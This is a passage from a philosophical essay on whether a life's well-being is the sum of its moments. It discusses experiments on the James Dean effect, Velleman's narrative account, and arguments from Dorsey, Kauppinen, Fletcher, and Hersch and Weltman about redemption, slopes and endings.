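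In one story, Alex discovers a drug at 35 that cures a painful disease, and the world praises him until he dies at 75. A second version adds that people later find out that the drug causes serious birth defects, and that it did more harm than good. In another story, the government jails Jose, a political activist, as a traitor at 35 and keeps him in terrible conditions until he dies at 75. A second version adds that his country later comes to see him as a hero and a far-sighted thinker. The average ratings were:

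| Life | Goodness | Happiness | Unhappiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex, up to his death | 86.0 | 84.8 | 18.4 |
| Alex, with the later discovery | 57.9 | 71.7 | 31.6 |
| Jose, up to his death | 24.6 | 30.0 | 71.1 |
| Jose, with the later recognition | 46.1 | 38.8 | 64.8 |

All six differences are statistically significant and larger than we would expect from careless answers, since the students rated one uneventful life twice, at the start and at the end, and its two average ratings differed by less than 3 points.

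Each man's experiences are the same in both versions of his story, so any rule that scores a life by how it felt from moment to moment must give both versions the same score, whether it uses a sum, an average, or the peak and the end. The students may have thought that a life can be better or worse for reasons other than how it felt, such as what the person achieved. That could justify the change in the goodness ratings but not the change in the happiness ratings, because nothing that happens after Jose's death can change how happy he was in prison.

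Rozin and Stellar offer several explanations for the happiness ratings. The students' opinion of the whole life may have influenced their answers about happiness. They may not have understood happiness as the sum of what the person felt. Or they may have found it hard to set aside something that they knew and Jose did not. If the first or third explanation is right, the students let the later event affect their happiness ratings when it shouldn't have. They may then have given it too much weight in the goodness ratings as well, although those changed about twice as much.

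Alex's story has another problem. The drug causes birth defects, so it presumably did harm while he was alive, and only the discovery came after his death. Students may have rated his life lower because they learned of this harm, not because the discovery itself made his life worse. Jose's story is a cleaner test because his country's change of mind came after his death.

It's also doubtful that the students had a settled view about events after death. If some of them thought such events mattered and others didn't, the students who lowered Alex's rating most should also have raised Jose's most. But the two changes were almost unrelated. For the goodness ratings, students who lowered Alex's more tended to raise Jose's slightly less, with a correlation of only 0.16. This may be partly noise, since even the two ratings of the uneventful life's goodness had a correlation of only 0.70.

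Students who were more religious did not respond noticeably more to the later events, but Rozin and Stellar didn't ask whether students believed in an afterlife. The researchers expect larger effects in traditional cultures, where people might count the success of someone's children after her death when judging her life, but they tested only American students.

### What the ratings measure

Some philosophers, including Velleman, connect the value of a life with the story it makes. Readers who rate a life may therefore be rating the story. Rozin and Stellar asked 30 other undergraduates how good a story each life was, and their average answers correlated at 0.84 with the first group's ratings of how good the lives were. However, these undergraduates seem to have called a story good mainly when it ended well.

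The researchers therefore asked 38 more undergraduates how engaging each life would be as a film or a book. This time, the correlation between these ratings and the goodness of the life was only 0.06. Jose's life with the later recognition was rated the most engaging but the second worst as a life. The least engaging life belonged to Jerry, who works hard, raises two children in a small town and goes fly-fishing, and it was rated the second best. Among lives with the same kind of ending, the more engaging ones tended to be rated better. The correlations were 0.48 for eight lives that ended well and 0.38 for seven that ended badly, but with so few lives they could easily be due to chance.

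Readers may also confuse a good life with a good person. In four experiments, Newman, Lockhart and Keil (2010, *"End-of-life" biases in moral evaluations of others*) found that people judging someone's moral character gave extra weight to how he behaved at the end of his life, even if he had behaved differently for much longer. This happened only when he changed his behaviour intentionally just before he died, apparently because people thought the change revealed his true self. The James Dean effect must have another cause, since a few less happy years reveal nothing about a person's character. But if readers prefer a life that goes from cruelty to kindness over the reverse, they may admire the person more without thinking the life was better for him.

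When people rate how good a life is, they may partly be judging how meaningful it is. Fuhrer and Cova (2022), in *What makes a life meaningful?*, found that people's judgments of how meaningful a life is depend on its parts, their order, and whether they form a coherent whole. This is more direct evidence that ordinary people care about the shape of a life, but a life could be meaningful without being good for the person who lives it. Someone who holds that well-being adds up can therefore accept that order affects meaning and deny that it affects well-being. Still, people do seem to connect meaning with a good life. In *Individual differences in lay conceptions* (2026), people judged happy lives and meaningful lives to be more typical of a good life than lives full of novelty and exploration.

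Averaging may also come from how readers understand the question. They may be rating how good Jen's life was while it lasted, like the traveller asked to rate a trip to the Grand Canyon. If so, their ratings don't imply that another 30 happy years would be worth nothing to her. They might care more about length if they had to choose between the two lives, as people did when they chose between sounds.

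### Choosing one's own future

If the James Dean ratings measured what is good for a person, someone who has had thirty wonderful years and can expect five mildly pleasant ones before she dies would be better off dying now. Few people in her position would refuse the extra years, and few of her friends would advise her to. The people rating the lives can find the shorter one more attractive as a whole without thinking that she should give up her remaining years, because they aren't deciding whether anyone should die.

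The Solzhenitsyn effect is easier to reconcile with choice. After thirty terrible years, someone might well want to live through five moderately bad ones because she hopes things will keep improving, or because she wants to see her children again. Those are reasons to go on living, but they don't show that the bad years themselves would make her life better.

People also care about what lies ahead of them. *It's Not the Slope that Matters*, a philosophical paper, compares two characters who have the same total well-being. Forwards Button has 2 units in infancy, then 5, 10, 15 and 20 in old age. Backwards Button is born old and has the same amounts in reverse. Halfway through, Forwards Button has the better times ahead of him, so a person living either life would prefer his future. She can prefer it simply because it contains more well-being, without caring whether her life as a whole improves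 over time. She may also be glad to have the worst times behind her. Neither reason applies to a reader comparing the two finished lives, because both are entirely in the past.

Readers might imagine themselves living the life they are rating. Rozin and Stellar asked students how good each life would be for them personally, how good it was in general, and how good it would be for their child. For the four stories about Alex and Jose, the personal ratings had an average correlation of 0.78 with the general ratings and 0.70 with the ratings for a child. The students judged the lives in much the same way from all three points of view, but they already knew how each life would turn out when they rated it.

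People planning their own lives don't know how happy their future years will be, and they tend to be optimistic. *Why We Believe the Future Will Feel Better* (Urban, 2025) reports four experiments in Norway and the United States in which people predicted more happiness and meaning in their future than they remembered from their past. Someone who hears that her next five years will be only mildly pleasant may therefore expect better. A reader can't do the same for Jen, because the description specifies how happy her years were.

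## Velleman's argument that a life's value is not a sum of its moments

In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), Velleman argues that how good each moment of a life was doesn't settle how good the life was. He compares two lives. The uphill life starts with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, and leads to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The downhill life starts with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, and ends with disasters in midlife and misery in old age. We can match every moment in one life with an equally good moment in the other, so the sums are equal. Velleman thinks most people would still call the uphill life better.

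Velleman claims only that the preference for the uphill life is reasonable to consider, not that it is right. A plain sum of a life's moments rules that preference out from the start. But a sum that gives later years more weight also favours the uphill life, so Velleman needs other cases to show that weighting the moments can't solve the problem.

Velleman also argues that if a life's value were a sum, early years would give people a permanent head start or handicap. Each good year would raise the lowest total a life could end with, and each bad year would lower the highest. Yet someone who has read the opening chapters of a biography doesn't think that fifteen good years have given the subject a permanent head start. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the limits would be very wide. Suppose a life lasts 80 years and each year scores between −10 and 10. After fifteen years at 8,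 the total could still end up anywhere between −530 and 770, and after fifteen years at −8, anywhere between −770 and 530. A reader could accept that a life's value is a sum and still think that it depends almost entirely on the later years.

### Why the story matters and not just the slope

Velleman takes one of his cases from the philosopher Michael Slote. One politician spends years out of power, then wins high office and does great good. Another wins the same office when young and does as much good, then loses power and never regains it. Slote thinks the first politician is more fortunate because goods count for more when they come late in life.

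Velleman imagines asking a politician who doesn't know his own age whether he would like his ten successful years in his thirties or his fifties. Velleman suspects that the politician wouldn't care, but he would if he learned that the later success would come at the end of a long rise and the earlier one just before a collapse. Velleman concludes that timing matters because it affects what a success means in the story of a life. For example, an election victory can mean that the early frustrations are over, or that the later failures haven't started yet.

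To test whether an improving life is better only because of its upward slope, Velleman compares a politician whose years of toil end in election victory with one who wins the lottery and retires young. We can suppose that both lives improve by the same amount. Velleman thinks the victory still adds more to the value of the life, because it rewards the earlier work and shows that it was worthwhile, whereas the lottery win makes the work pointless.

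Velleman's best-known example compares two lives. In the first, you spend ten troubled years married to someone, divorce, and immediately remarry happily. In the second, the troubled years lead to happiness with the same person. You are equally well off at each moment in both lives. But in the first life you later regard the ten years as a dead loss, while in the second you regard them as the foundation of your happiness. Velleman says the second life can be better because it redeems the bad years.

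An obvious objection is that you wanted your first marriage to succeed, and only one of the lives fulfils that desire. Velleman replies by supposing that you also wanted, just as strongly, to leave and start again with someone else, but never acted on that desire. Each life then fulfils one old desire and frustrates the other, and he still prefers the one in which the first marriage succeeds. He prefers it because your efforts succeed, not because you get something you once wanted.

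### What "irreducible" means

If the troubled decade scores 2 and the happy decade scores 8, both marriages are (2, 8). Any formula that uses only the scores and their order then gives both marriages the same value, even if it weights the decades differently, adds a bonus for improvement or subtracts a penalty for drops. If we accept these scores, the marriages therefore challenge adding more seriously than the uphill and downhill lives do.

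Velleman explains the difference by comparing a life with a society. Some people think that a fair distribution of benefits is good in addition to the benefits. We can work out how fair a distribution is from a list of the shares if fairness depends only on their sizes, but not if it also depends on what people deserve. Velleman calls a good strongly irreducible when such a list isn't enough to determine it, and he thinks the value of a life is like this. The philosophers John Bigelow, John Campbell and Robert Pargetter disagree. They hold that two people who are equally well off at every point in lives of the same length must have equally good lives.

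Velleman accepts that a life's value may happen to equal the sum of the values of its moments. The two would be equal for someone who spent a whole lifetime semiconscious and inactive, because such a life has almost no story.

He also suggests that some turns in a story may be so bad that no amount of happiness elsewhere can make up for them. This doesn't follow from irreducibility. Suppose redeeming the troubled marriage adds 3 to the value of the life, so that life scores 13 and the life with the divorce scores 10. No formula based on the scores of the decades alone can produce both numbers. But if the second marriage were happy enough to score 12 for its decade, the life with the divorce would score 14 and be the better life.

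### The viewpoint of a moment and the viewpoint of a life

Velleman explains why the values of moments might not add up by comparing them with judgments about someone's finances and health. When we judge how well off a man is financially, we ignore his health, even though illness may change how much good his money can do him. So we can't find out how well off he is overall by scoring his finances and health separately and adding the scores. Velleman says we likewise judge how well off someone is at a moment without considering other times, so the scores leave out how different times affect each other.

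Velleman thinks neither a person's interests in the moment nor his interests in his life as a whole automatically override the other, so the comparison with financial interests doesn't show that only the judgment about the whole life really matters. A person's overall interests matter more than his financial ones, but people can choose whether to think about money. They can't avoid living one moment at a time, and they also see their lives as a whole, so each viewpoint gives them real interests. For the same reason, Velleman rejects starting with the value of a whole life and dividing it among the moments.

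Velleman applies this argument to decisions about whether to prolong a patient's life. He compares them to choosing how a story should end, whereas people often say that a life is worth prolonging if the extra days would be good ones. On his view, a patient might rationally be willing to die despite having a few good weeks or months ahead of her, or want to live on despite having only hardship ahead. This would help defend the James Dean effect as a judgment about what is good for people. But it is surprising that Velleman makes the decision depend on which death would be the better ending, because he has just argued that a person's interests at a particular moment matter in their own right, which suggests that the good weeks should count too.

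Velleman draws a more extreme conclusion about animals. He argues that a cow can be well or badly off at a moment, but that these moments don't give its life as a whole any value for it, not even a value of zero, and that death can't harm it. He assumes that a cow can't think of itself as existing over time, so it can't care about how its good and bad moments fit together. He also holds that nothing can be good in itself for a creature that can't care about it.

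The same reasoning implies that a month of pain, taken as a whole, is no worse for the cow than a day of pain followed by a comfortable month. Each painful moment is bad for the cow, but Velleman says that one sequence of moments can't be better for it than another. Many people would rather give up his assumption about caring than accept this. Kauppinen (2014), in *The Narrative Calculus*, draws the milder conclusion that a dog's satisfactions can be added up, though he sees no reason to think the dog is better off with an unhappy puppyhood and a happy adulthood than the reverse.

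### Putting the story into the moments

Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, agrees with Velleman that relations between events matter. He thinks an uphill slope is usually a sign that someone's long-term projects succeeded, and that the success, not the slope, makes the life better. But he denies that this tells us whether well-being is additive. He breaks Velleman's argument into steps, which in outline are:

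1. If well-being is additive, the value of a life is the sum of how well off the person is at each moment.
2. Relations between events at different times help to determine the value of a life.
3. Those relations can't affect how well off the person is at any moment.
4. So the value of a life isn't the sum, and well-being isn't additive.

Dorsey rejects the third step. He imagines someone who wanders into a theatre full of college athletes and happens to win the Heisman Trophy, the award for the best player in American college football. This may be a good moment for him, but it would be better for a player who had trained for years. The training makes the moment itself better, so we can count that improvement as part of the moment's value and still treat the value of a life as the sum of the values of its moments.

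The marriages then look like this, with numbers chosen for illustration:

| | First decade | Second decade | Extra for the story | Whole life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story counts only for the whole: divorce | 2 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Story counts only for the whole: marriage matures | 2 | 8 | 3 | 13 |
| Story counts in the moments: divorce | 2 | 8 | none | 10 |
| Story counts in the moments: marriage matures | 4 | 9 | none | 13 |

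Both methods rank the lives the same way, and Dorsey thinks the choice between them matters little. Giving the moment a new score resembles the earlier fix to the restaurant example, but here the new score needn't reflect any difference in how the moment feels.

Velleman's claim that we judge a moment by what happens at that moment doesn't settle the dispute, because Dorsey can agree that only the trophy counts towards the score of the moment when the player wins it, and add that the trophy is worth more because he earned it. Dorsey says that if Velleman means we must ignore how the trophy relates to anything else, Velleman is just repeating the third step. But Velleman also appeals to how people ordinarily talk. We don't say that a man who died in the middle of his career was doing worse and worse towards the end because he kept acquiring ambitions that he would never fulfil. Nor do we say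 that a deprived child had a better childhood than it seemed because her hopes came true later. These examples support the third step, at least for relations to later events.

Kauppinen makes the same move as Dorsey but says more about how the scoring would work. He rejects what he calls moment internalism, the view that only what happens at a moment can determine its value, and he keeps the sum. He scores each event in a person's story by multiplying three things:

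narrative value = contribution to the person's goals × value of those goals × how far the person deserves success

The goals may be ones she had at the time or adopted later. She deserves success to the extent that she used her abilities to bring it about, so luck lowers the last number. Kauppinen adds up the scores of the events to get the value of the whole story, and accounts for ordinary goods such as pleasure separately.

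Suppose a happy marriage is worth 10, the couple's efforts give them a score of 0.8 for deserving it, and one painful quarrel contributes 0.1 towards it. The quarrel then has a narrative value of 0.1 × 10 × 0.8 = 0.8. If they divorce, and the quarrel contributes nothing to any later happiness, its narrative value is zero. Kauppinen admits that no procedure exists for finding such numbers and offers the formula as an aid to comparing lives. Even so, it shows that someone can add up the values of the events in a life without judging each event in isolation.

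It also explains the lottery case. Kauppinen borrows an example of two novelists from the philosopher Simon Keller. One finishes his book and becomes successful, while the other fails to finish but wins the lottery and enjoys the same benefits. Even if both really wanted fame and self-esteem, the first did more to bring them about, so the events that led to his success get a higher score.

Kauppinen also cites an argument against Velleman by Jeff McMahan. According to McMahan, Velleman accepts that later events can change how good a past period was for someone, so he has no good reason to deny that they can change how good a past moment was, since a moment is just a very short period. But it isn't clear that Velleman accepts the claim about periods. He says that a happy adulthood may compensate for an unhappy youth, which is a long period, without making the youth any better. He can say that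 later events change what a decade contributes to the life but not how well off the person was during it.

An objection from the philosopher Ben Bradley shows that choices aren't simple even if a life's value is the sum of its moments. Suppose Don has been married to Betty for twenty years and could now leave her for Megan. His future would be worth 10 with Betty and 12 with Megan. But staying would make the past twenty years worth 10, because his efforts in the marriage would have succeeded, and leaving would make them worth only 6. Staying therefore gives Don the better life (20 rather than 18), but leaving gives him the better future. If he cares only about his future, he should leave now, but at the start of the marriage, when all twenty years were still in his future, he should have planned to stay. Bradley finds it absurd that Don should change his mind just because time has passed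 as he expected.

Kauppinen accepts the change of mind. He thinks people may decide for themselves how to weigh their future against their life as a whole, although those with strong psychological ties to their past must give the whole life more weight. That seems reasonable as advice to Don, but it means the sum of his moments doesn't by itself determine what is in his interest. Velleman has a similar problem and says openly that self-interest is divided.

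### Two objections to the repair

Brown points out that Dorsey hasn't yet shown that the sum is correct. For that, the story must affect the value of the life only by affecting its moments. If the two decades of the marriage that matures score 4 and 9, but the story adds another 2 to the whole, the life is worth 15, not 13. Brown grants that the stronger claim, that the story matters only through the moments, is simpler and avoids counting the story twice, but he thinks it leads to two problems.

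One problem is that later events would have to change how well off someone was earlier. The trophy winner's training came before the award, but the value of a marriage's troubled years depends on what happens later. Brown imagines that the player celebrates the anniversary of his award, behaves insufferably and loses all his friends. It's hard to believe that this made him worse off at the moment he received the trophy. If it did, nobody can know how well off a person is now until her life is over, and perhaps not even then.

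Dorsey replies that the future needn't cause anything in the past. The trophy benefits the player when he wins it, and later events only help to determine how large that benefit is. Velleman would agree that no backward causation is involved, because a later event can make a promise false without changing the moment when someone made it. But this doesn't fully answer Brown, who also objects to the dependence on the future, which Dorsey accepts. In later work, Dorsey argues that when a long project succeeds, we think better of the time spent on it. Brown replies that we may be judging the whole period, not how well off the person was at each moment.

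We can keep the sum without letting the future change the past by giving all the credit to the later event. The troubled decade stays at 2, and the happy decade that redeems it rises from 8 to 11. The total is still 13, and each score depends only on the present and the past. This fits Velleman's remark that a good adulthood compensates for a bad youth without improving it. But we must then reject his claim that you are equally well off from day to day in the two happy marriages. Dorsey's trophy example makes rejecting it easier, since an earned success seems better at the time than a lucky one.

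This method fails for events after death, because the person's life has no later moment to credit. Velleman allows that a life story may continue after death, so the recognition that Jose, the jailed activist whom students rated, received after his death could improve his life without improving any moment of it. Kauppinen instead credits the times when the person was working towards the goal. Someone who wants to hold that a life's value is the sum of its moments must do the same, or deny that events after death make a life better.

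Brown also objects that the repair undermines the example that started the argument. Suppose the uphill life scores (2, 8) and the downhill life scores (8, 2). If these scores leave out the story, we have to correct them, perhaps to (4, 9) and (7, 1). The totals are then 13 and 8, and it is no longer puzzling that the uphill life is better. If the scores already include the story, both lives total 10, and anyone who values a life by adding its scores must deny that the uphill life is better.

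A supporter of the sum can reply that the lives were equal only before the correction. Brown compares this to a view about populations on which benefits to worse-off people count for more, so that two populations with equal total well-being can differ in moral value. He accepts that we can describe the lives this way, but says that doing so assumes Dorsey's view and so can't support it. He also doubts that our intuitions were about uncorrected scores, since Dorsey claims that we ordinarily take the story into account when we judge a moment.

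But part of this reply to Brown seems right. Velleman thinks that relations to other times never affect the value of a moment, so his scores already leave them out. Both sides can therefore agree that the two lives have equal uncorrected totals and that the uphill life is better. They disagree about whether the difference in value belongs to the moments or only to the life as a whole. Comparing the two lives doesn't settle this, so it shows neither that Dorsey is right nor that well-being isn't additive. Brown concludes that the two ideas are consistent but that it is simpler to let the story affect the value of the life directly.

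### What makes a later good redeem an earlier bad

Everyone in this debate needs to explain when a later success redeems an earlier misfortune and when it merely comes after it. Velleman's main example is learning from a tragedy. If a life's well-being were just the sum of its moments, he says, someone urged to learn from her tragedy could reply that she would rather read a book, since an equally valuable lesson from the book would make up for the tragedy just as well. He thinks only a lesson drawn from the tragedy can give it a meaningful place in her life.

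It's not obvious what having a meaningful place amounts to. In the National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good*, Connie Rosati says that a later event changes the meaning of an earlier one if it changes what we can truthfully say about the earlier event and how it is appropriate to feel about it. When a pianist succeeds, we can say that her years of study were worthwhile. But Rosati doubts that this adds anything to the fact that the pianist achieved something valuable or carried out a sensible plan for her life. She suspects that the stories people tell about themselves do more good by helping them value their lives and keep going, especially after a failure.

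Kauppinen's formula gives a more definite answer. An earlier struggle can lead a person to adopt better goals, as when an alcoholic hits rock bottom and realises how much his family matters. It can also make the person more capable of reaching later goals, or make their eventual success more deserved even if they were working towards something else at the time.

The formula has to include desert. Suppose a woman meets her second husband in the waiting room of the counsellor who failed to save her first marriage. The first marriage helped to bring about the second, but only by chance, and it seems too much to say that the meeting redeemed the first. On Kauppinen's account, the meeting redeems little because she did little to bring it about.

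Portmore (2007), in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, thinks that success benefits people more when they have sacrificed more for it. He imagines people who equally want the same result. Abe believes he has to press a button once to get it, and Bert believes he has to press one for an hour a day for a year. Carl's button is stiffer than Bert's, so he has twice as many minor aches and pains. Portmore thinks success would benefit Bert more than Abe, and Carl more than Bert. He argues that the difference comes from how much they sacrificed, not how hard they worked.

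Kauppinen describes another of Portmore's cases, in which two athletes train equally long for an Olympic medal. Fred loves training alone, while Greg would rather be with his family. Portmore thinks a medal would be worth more to Greg because he gave up more. Kauppinen agrees but says that Greg deserves the medal more because he needed more willpower. Separating the two explanations would require a case of sacrifice without willpower.

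Neither explanation fully covers Velleman's uphill life. A deprived child hasn't given up anything for a goal, and her deprivation may not help her later. Kauppinen mentions a similar problem, which he credits to Elizabeth Harman. One gay man lives through a change from exclusion to acceptance, and another lives through the reverse. Neither did anything to bring the change about, yet the first life still seems better. Kauppinen tentatively suggests that someone who identifies with a group may share in its success or failure. If that isn't convincing, either redemption doesn't require effort or sacrifice, or something other than redemption makes the first life better.

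Portmore also uses redemption to explain why it can be rational to honour sunk costs, the unrecoverable costs that economists usually advise people to ignore. If staying with Betty would redeem twenty years of sacrifice, Don has a reason to stay that he wouldn't have if they had just met. The strength of that reason depends on his chance of making the marriage work, and it can't justify staying if doing so would require too great a further sacrifice.

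Redemption also can't add more value than the misfortune took away, because people would then have a reason to seek out misfortunes in order to redeem them. In the example, a marriage that was happy throughout would score 8 + 8 = 16, so the troubled decade took away 6 and redemption gave back 3. Velleman says that learning from a misfortune somehow cancels the loss entirely, which would raise the redeemed life to 16 as well. A person looking at her life as a whole would then have no reason to prefer the marriage that was happy from the start. Kauppinen avoids this by saying that, other things being equal, people are better off without failure and hardship. Velleman can say instead that she still has a reason to avoid the bad years, because they would be bad for her while she was living through them.

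## Other explanations of why an uphill life seems better

Velleman and Kauppinen think uphill lives tend to be better because of the stories they make, but some uphill lives have hardly any story. For example, a child whose deprivation ends when a rich aunt takes her in hasn't struggled for anything, yet many people would still say it was better for the bad years to come first. Some philosophers explain this preference without appealing to narrative. Others deny that the order of good and bad times affects how good a life is, and try to explain why it seems to.

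### Gains and losses

Joshua Glasgow holds that gaining well-being is in itself good for a person and losing it is bad. If someone's well-being is 5 on Tuesday and 10 on Wednesday, the improvement is good for her in addition to the well-being she has on each day. Kamm (2003), in *Rescuing Ivan Ilych*, also thinks that rising is better than falling, even between lives that redeem their bad times equally well. This view applies to the case of the lucky child, and it fits the way people regret what they have lost.

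Suppose each gain adds half its size to the value of a life and each loss subtracts half its size. A life with successive scores of 2, 5 and 8 has a total of 15 and two gains of 3, so it is worth 18, while a life with the same scores in reverse is worth 12. This simplest version of the view amounts to a bonus for ending higher than one started, because any temporary rise is cancelled out by the fall that follows it. If losses count for more than gains, the ups and downs in between matter too.

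Dorsey objects that if improvement were good in itself, an improving weekend would be better than a declining one, which he finds hard to believe. But most of the museum visitors who rated five weekends did want them to improve. His other example isolates the slope better. A computer stimulates two people's pleasure for their whole lives. One person's pleasure starts at neutral and rises twice a year, and the other person gets the same amounts in reverse order. Both lives contain only bare pleasure, and Dorsey can't see why its timing would matter.

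Gil Hersch and Daniel Weltman raise a different problem in *It's Not the Slope that Matters*. Someone whose life starts badly and improves misses out on exactly as much well-being early on as someone with the reverse life loses later. A person who fails to get her dream job may regret it bitterly even if her life keeps improving. If missing out is as bad as losing, the two lives are again equally good. Glasgow can answer that losing is worse, since few people regret never meeting a friend as much as losing one. But much of that difference is grief, which the scores for the later years already include.

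The most serious objection, which Fletcher raises in *All's Well That Ends Well?*, is that we can make a life slope upward by making its beginning worse. He imagines that you are near the end of your life and an accident has erased your memory of the first half. The second half has gone very well. You have hired an investigator to look into your early years, and he phones with the good news that they were horrible, so your life went uphill. It seems absurd to have hoped for this.

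You would also have lost a great deal of well-being, so Fletcher adds cases in which the loss is smaller. In one, two parents move from Nice Town to Underwhelming Town so that their child's early years will be slightly worse than her adult life, which the move doesn't affect. In another, a young adult leaves parties early and reads slightly less enjoyable books so that the second half of his life will be better than the first. If an uphill shape contributed to lifetime well-being, these people would have some reason to act this way. Fletcher thinks they have none, and concludes that the shape doesn't contribute to lifetime well-being.

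Glasgow replies that the harm always outweighs the benefit of the slope. He suggests that a slope may always be worth less than the difference between the first and last moments. Fletcher calls this coherent but ad hoc. He says it would be a striking coincidence if slope had some value but even a fractional loss of well-being were enough to outweigh it.

The coincidence is smaller than Fletcher suggests if the bonus depends on the size of the gain. In the example, lowering the first score by 1 takes 1 from the total and raises the bonus for the slope by only 0.5. A smaller reduction raises the bonus by less, so making the beginning worse never makes the life better overall. The slope still makes a difference of 6 points between (2, 5, 8) and (8, 5, 2).

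This works because each score covers a long period. If the bonus depended on the first and last days, parents could get all of it by making their child's first day miserable. Glasgow's limit would prevent this by making the slope worth less than a single day's difference in well-being, but then the slope would hardly matter in an 80-year life. He could instead measure gains between longer periods, such as decades, and ignore brief dips. The parents would still have a reason to move to Underwhelming Town, though a weaker one than their reason to stay. Fletcher finds even that implausible, but it is hard to rule out a reason when a much stronger one opposes it.

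### The prime of life

Michael Slote thinks that well-being in childhood and old age counts for less than well-being in the prime of life, when a person is biologically mature. He says that "we have a definite tendency to discount youthful misfortune or success" (quoted in Adrian Piper, *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*). He compares childhood to dreams, which can be delightful or frightening at the time but make little difference to how well a life has gone.

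Giving the prime of life more weight doesn't automatically favour an uphill life. If childhood and old age count half as much as the years between them, (2, 5, 8) scores 1 + 5 + 4 = 10, and (8, 5, 2) also scores 10. The uphill life scores higher only if childhood counts for less than old age, or if the prime falls late enough to include more of the good years. Velleman's uphill life, with its success in middle age, may meet the second condition. Slote's separate claim that later goods count for more would also favour the uphill life.

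People may discount childhood successes just because they are small. A school trophy is a lesser good than a successful career, which would explain a lower score for the day someone won it. To show that the time of life matters in itself, Slote needs to compare the same good or bad at two ages, and such cases don't support him. An hour of severe pain doesn't seem less bad for a child of six than for an adult of forty. In *Children's Prudential Value*, Skelton finds several views about children's well-being puzzling, including the claim that childhood goods count for less.

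Slote could reply that the pain is just as bad for the child at the time and matters less only to her life as a whole. This reply is harder to make about a child who will never grow up. Fletcher considers children with life-limiting conditions who die very young, and thinks it is better for such a child's life to improve than to decline. The prime of life can't explain this, because these children never reach it. They also have few long-term projects that could succeed or fail, so projects are unlikely to explain it either.

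### The end of a life

Fletcher proposes that an uphill life is better because it ends well, which could hold even in very short lives and would give nobody a reason to worsen a beginning. On the view he calls End of Life, well-being at the end of a life contributes more to lifetime well-being than well-being at any other point. If the last period counts twice, (2, 5, 8) is worth 23 and (8, 5, 2) is worth 17. Making the first period worse only lowers the total, so the parents have no reason to leave Nice Town.

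Fletcher also supports the view with cases that don't involve slopes. In one, you must choose when you or someone you love will suffer an episode of excruciating pain, and you will immediately forget the choice. Fletcher thinks you wouldn't choose the last moments of life, even though pain at that point has no later effects. In another, two strangers are in equal pain, one in the middle of life and the other at the end, and you have only one dose of painkiller. Fletcher would give it to the one who is dying.

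Fletcher argues that these cases show more than that we don't want people to suffer, because we would find it much worse to learn that a loved one had died in pain than to learn that she had once been in equal pain in midlife. But part of the difference may be that we want her to have had some relief afterwards. It is also hard to compare the two cases without being influenced by how often we would think about her death.

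Fletcher's case of two vets removes some of these complications. One vet's vaccinations cause dogs pain in the middle of their lives, which they immediately forget, and he later puts them down painlessly. The other vaccinates them painlessly and later puts them down painfully. Fletcher thinks an owner has some reason to choose the first vet. A dog has no life story for its death to spoil, so narrative can't explain the choice. The choice also conflicts with Velleman's view that an animal's moments don't add up to a life that is better or worse for it. However, an owner may prefer the first vet for her own sake, because she wants to remember a peaceful death.

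Fletcher compares lives to novels, which a bad ending can ruin more easily than a bad middle chapter. He doesn't think he is confusing good lives with good stories, since everyone knows that a tragedy can be a great play about a terrible life. The comparison also gives him a reply to Dorsey's weekend example. The end of a novel has a special importance that the end of each chapter lacks, so the end of a life can matter more than the end of a weekend. Dorsey anticipates this reply and imagines someone who exists only from Friday to Sunday, so that the weekend is a whole life. Fletcher accepts that an uphill weekend would be better for such a person. He thinks Dorsey's pleasure machine example seems to show otherwise partly because it involves no pain. He also thinks that ending a life in pain would seem worse than beginning it in equal pain.

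A harder question is whether a person could benefit from dying sooner. Fletcher says yes, because otherwise endings could only break ties, and he has already criticised defenders of slopes for making that kind of move. He points to people who want to die before they decline. It seems better to him to die fully aware than to live a few more days with only basic sensory pleasure. This would partly support the readers who preferred a wonderful life without extra, mildly pleasant years.

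If the end of a life counts extra, how far that vindicates the preference for an uphill life depends on how long the end lasts and how much extra weight it gets. Suppose the last decade counts twice. Someone who has just finished a decade at 9 would then do better to die than to live through another at 4, because the new decade would add 8 but the previous one would lose its extra 9. Few people would accept that. Fletcher avoids this result by suggesting that the end may be as short as the last few hours of conscious life.

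But an 80-year life contains about 700,000 hours, so a few hours are a very small part of it. If the last five counted a hundred times as much as other hours, they would matter as much as three ordinary weeks. This could decide between two vets, but it is too little to explain a strong preference for Velleman's uphill life. For five hours to count as much as a decade, the multiplier would have to be about 17,500. Someone whose life could end at a wellbeing level of 9 would then do better to die than to live another year at level 8. People who prefer the uphill life also seem unlikely to be thinking about its last hours. If it ended with a painful day and the downhill life with a pleasant one, most people would probably still prefer the uphill life, because they like it for its good decades. Fletcher does allow that endings may be only one of several things that matter.

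### Wanting better things ahead

Hersch and Weltman think we can explain the preference without giving special value to slopes or endings. In *It's Not the Slope that Matters*, they argue that the lives of Forwards and Backwards Button, which each total 52, are equally good, although anyone living either life would sensibly want the good things to be ahead of him.

Wanting a rising future is reasonable even if only the total matters. Backwards Button's life goes 20, 15, 10, 5, 2, and Forwards Button's goes 2, 5, 10, 15, 20. After the third stage, Backwards Button would love to swap futures with Forwards Button, because his life would then go 20, 15, 10, 15, 20 and his total would rise from 52 to 80. That life is shaped like a V and ends no higher than it began. If Forwards Button swapped at the same point, his life would go 2, 5, 10, 5, 2 and his total would fall from 52 to 24.

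Kamm would say that we also want the slope itself to lead towards the good. She notes that although a person in decline keeps adding to the good in her life, each new moment adds less than the ones before. Hersch and Weltman reply that more good in each future moment means more good overall, so we don't need to value the slope separately. They imagine a genie who offers to replace five past years of suffering with five years of happiness. A happy person wouldn't refuse just to keep her life's upward slope. But like Fletcher's phone call, this example compares lives with different total amounts of good, and someone who values the slope need only claim that it matters less than five years of suffering.

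This wish can't directly explain a preference between two finished lives, but Hersch and Weltman reply that a judgment from someone's deathbed is still a judgment from a moment in her life. At that moment, the best times of an uphill life are recent and easy to remember. But Backwards Button has the same advantage near the beginning of his life, when his best years have just happened. Over the two complete lives, the pleasures of remembering recent good times balance out. If so, people who prefer the uphill life as a whole are judging it from the perspective of its end.

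Hersch and Weltman also question whether the value of a story depends on the order of its events. They describe someone who tells you about Button's life but can't remember which Button it was. You could still say a good deal about how well his life went, so order isn't everything, but nobody denies that. In their other example, the film *Tenet*, the same events come at the start of a friendship for one character and near its end for the other, who is travelling in the opposite direction through time. They think both could value these events equally. They may be right, but we can't learn much about a man whose career collapses from a friendship that two people experience in opposite directions.

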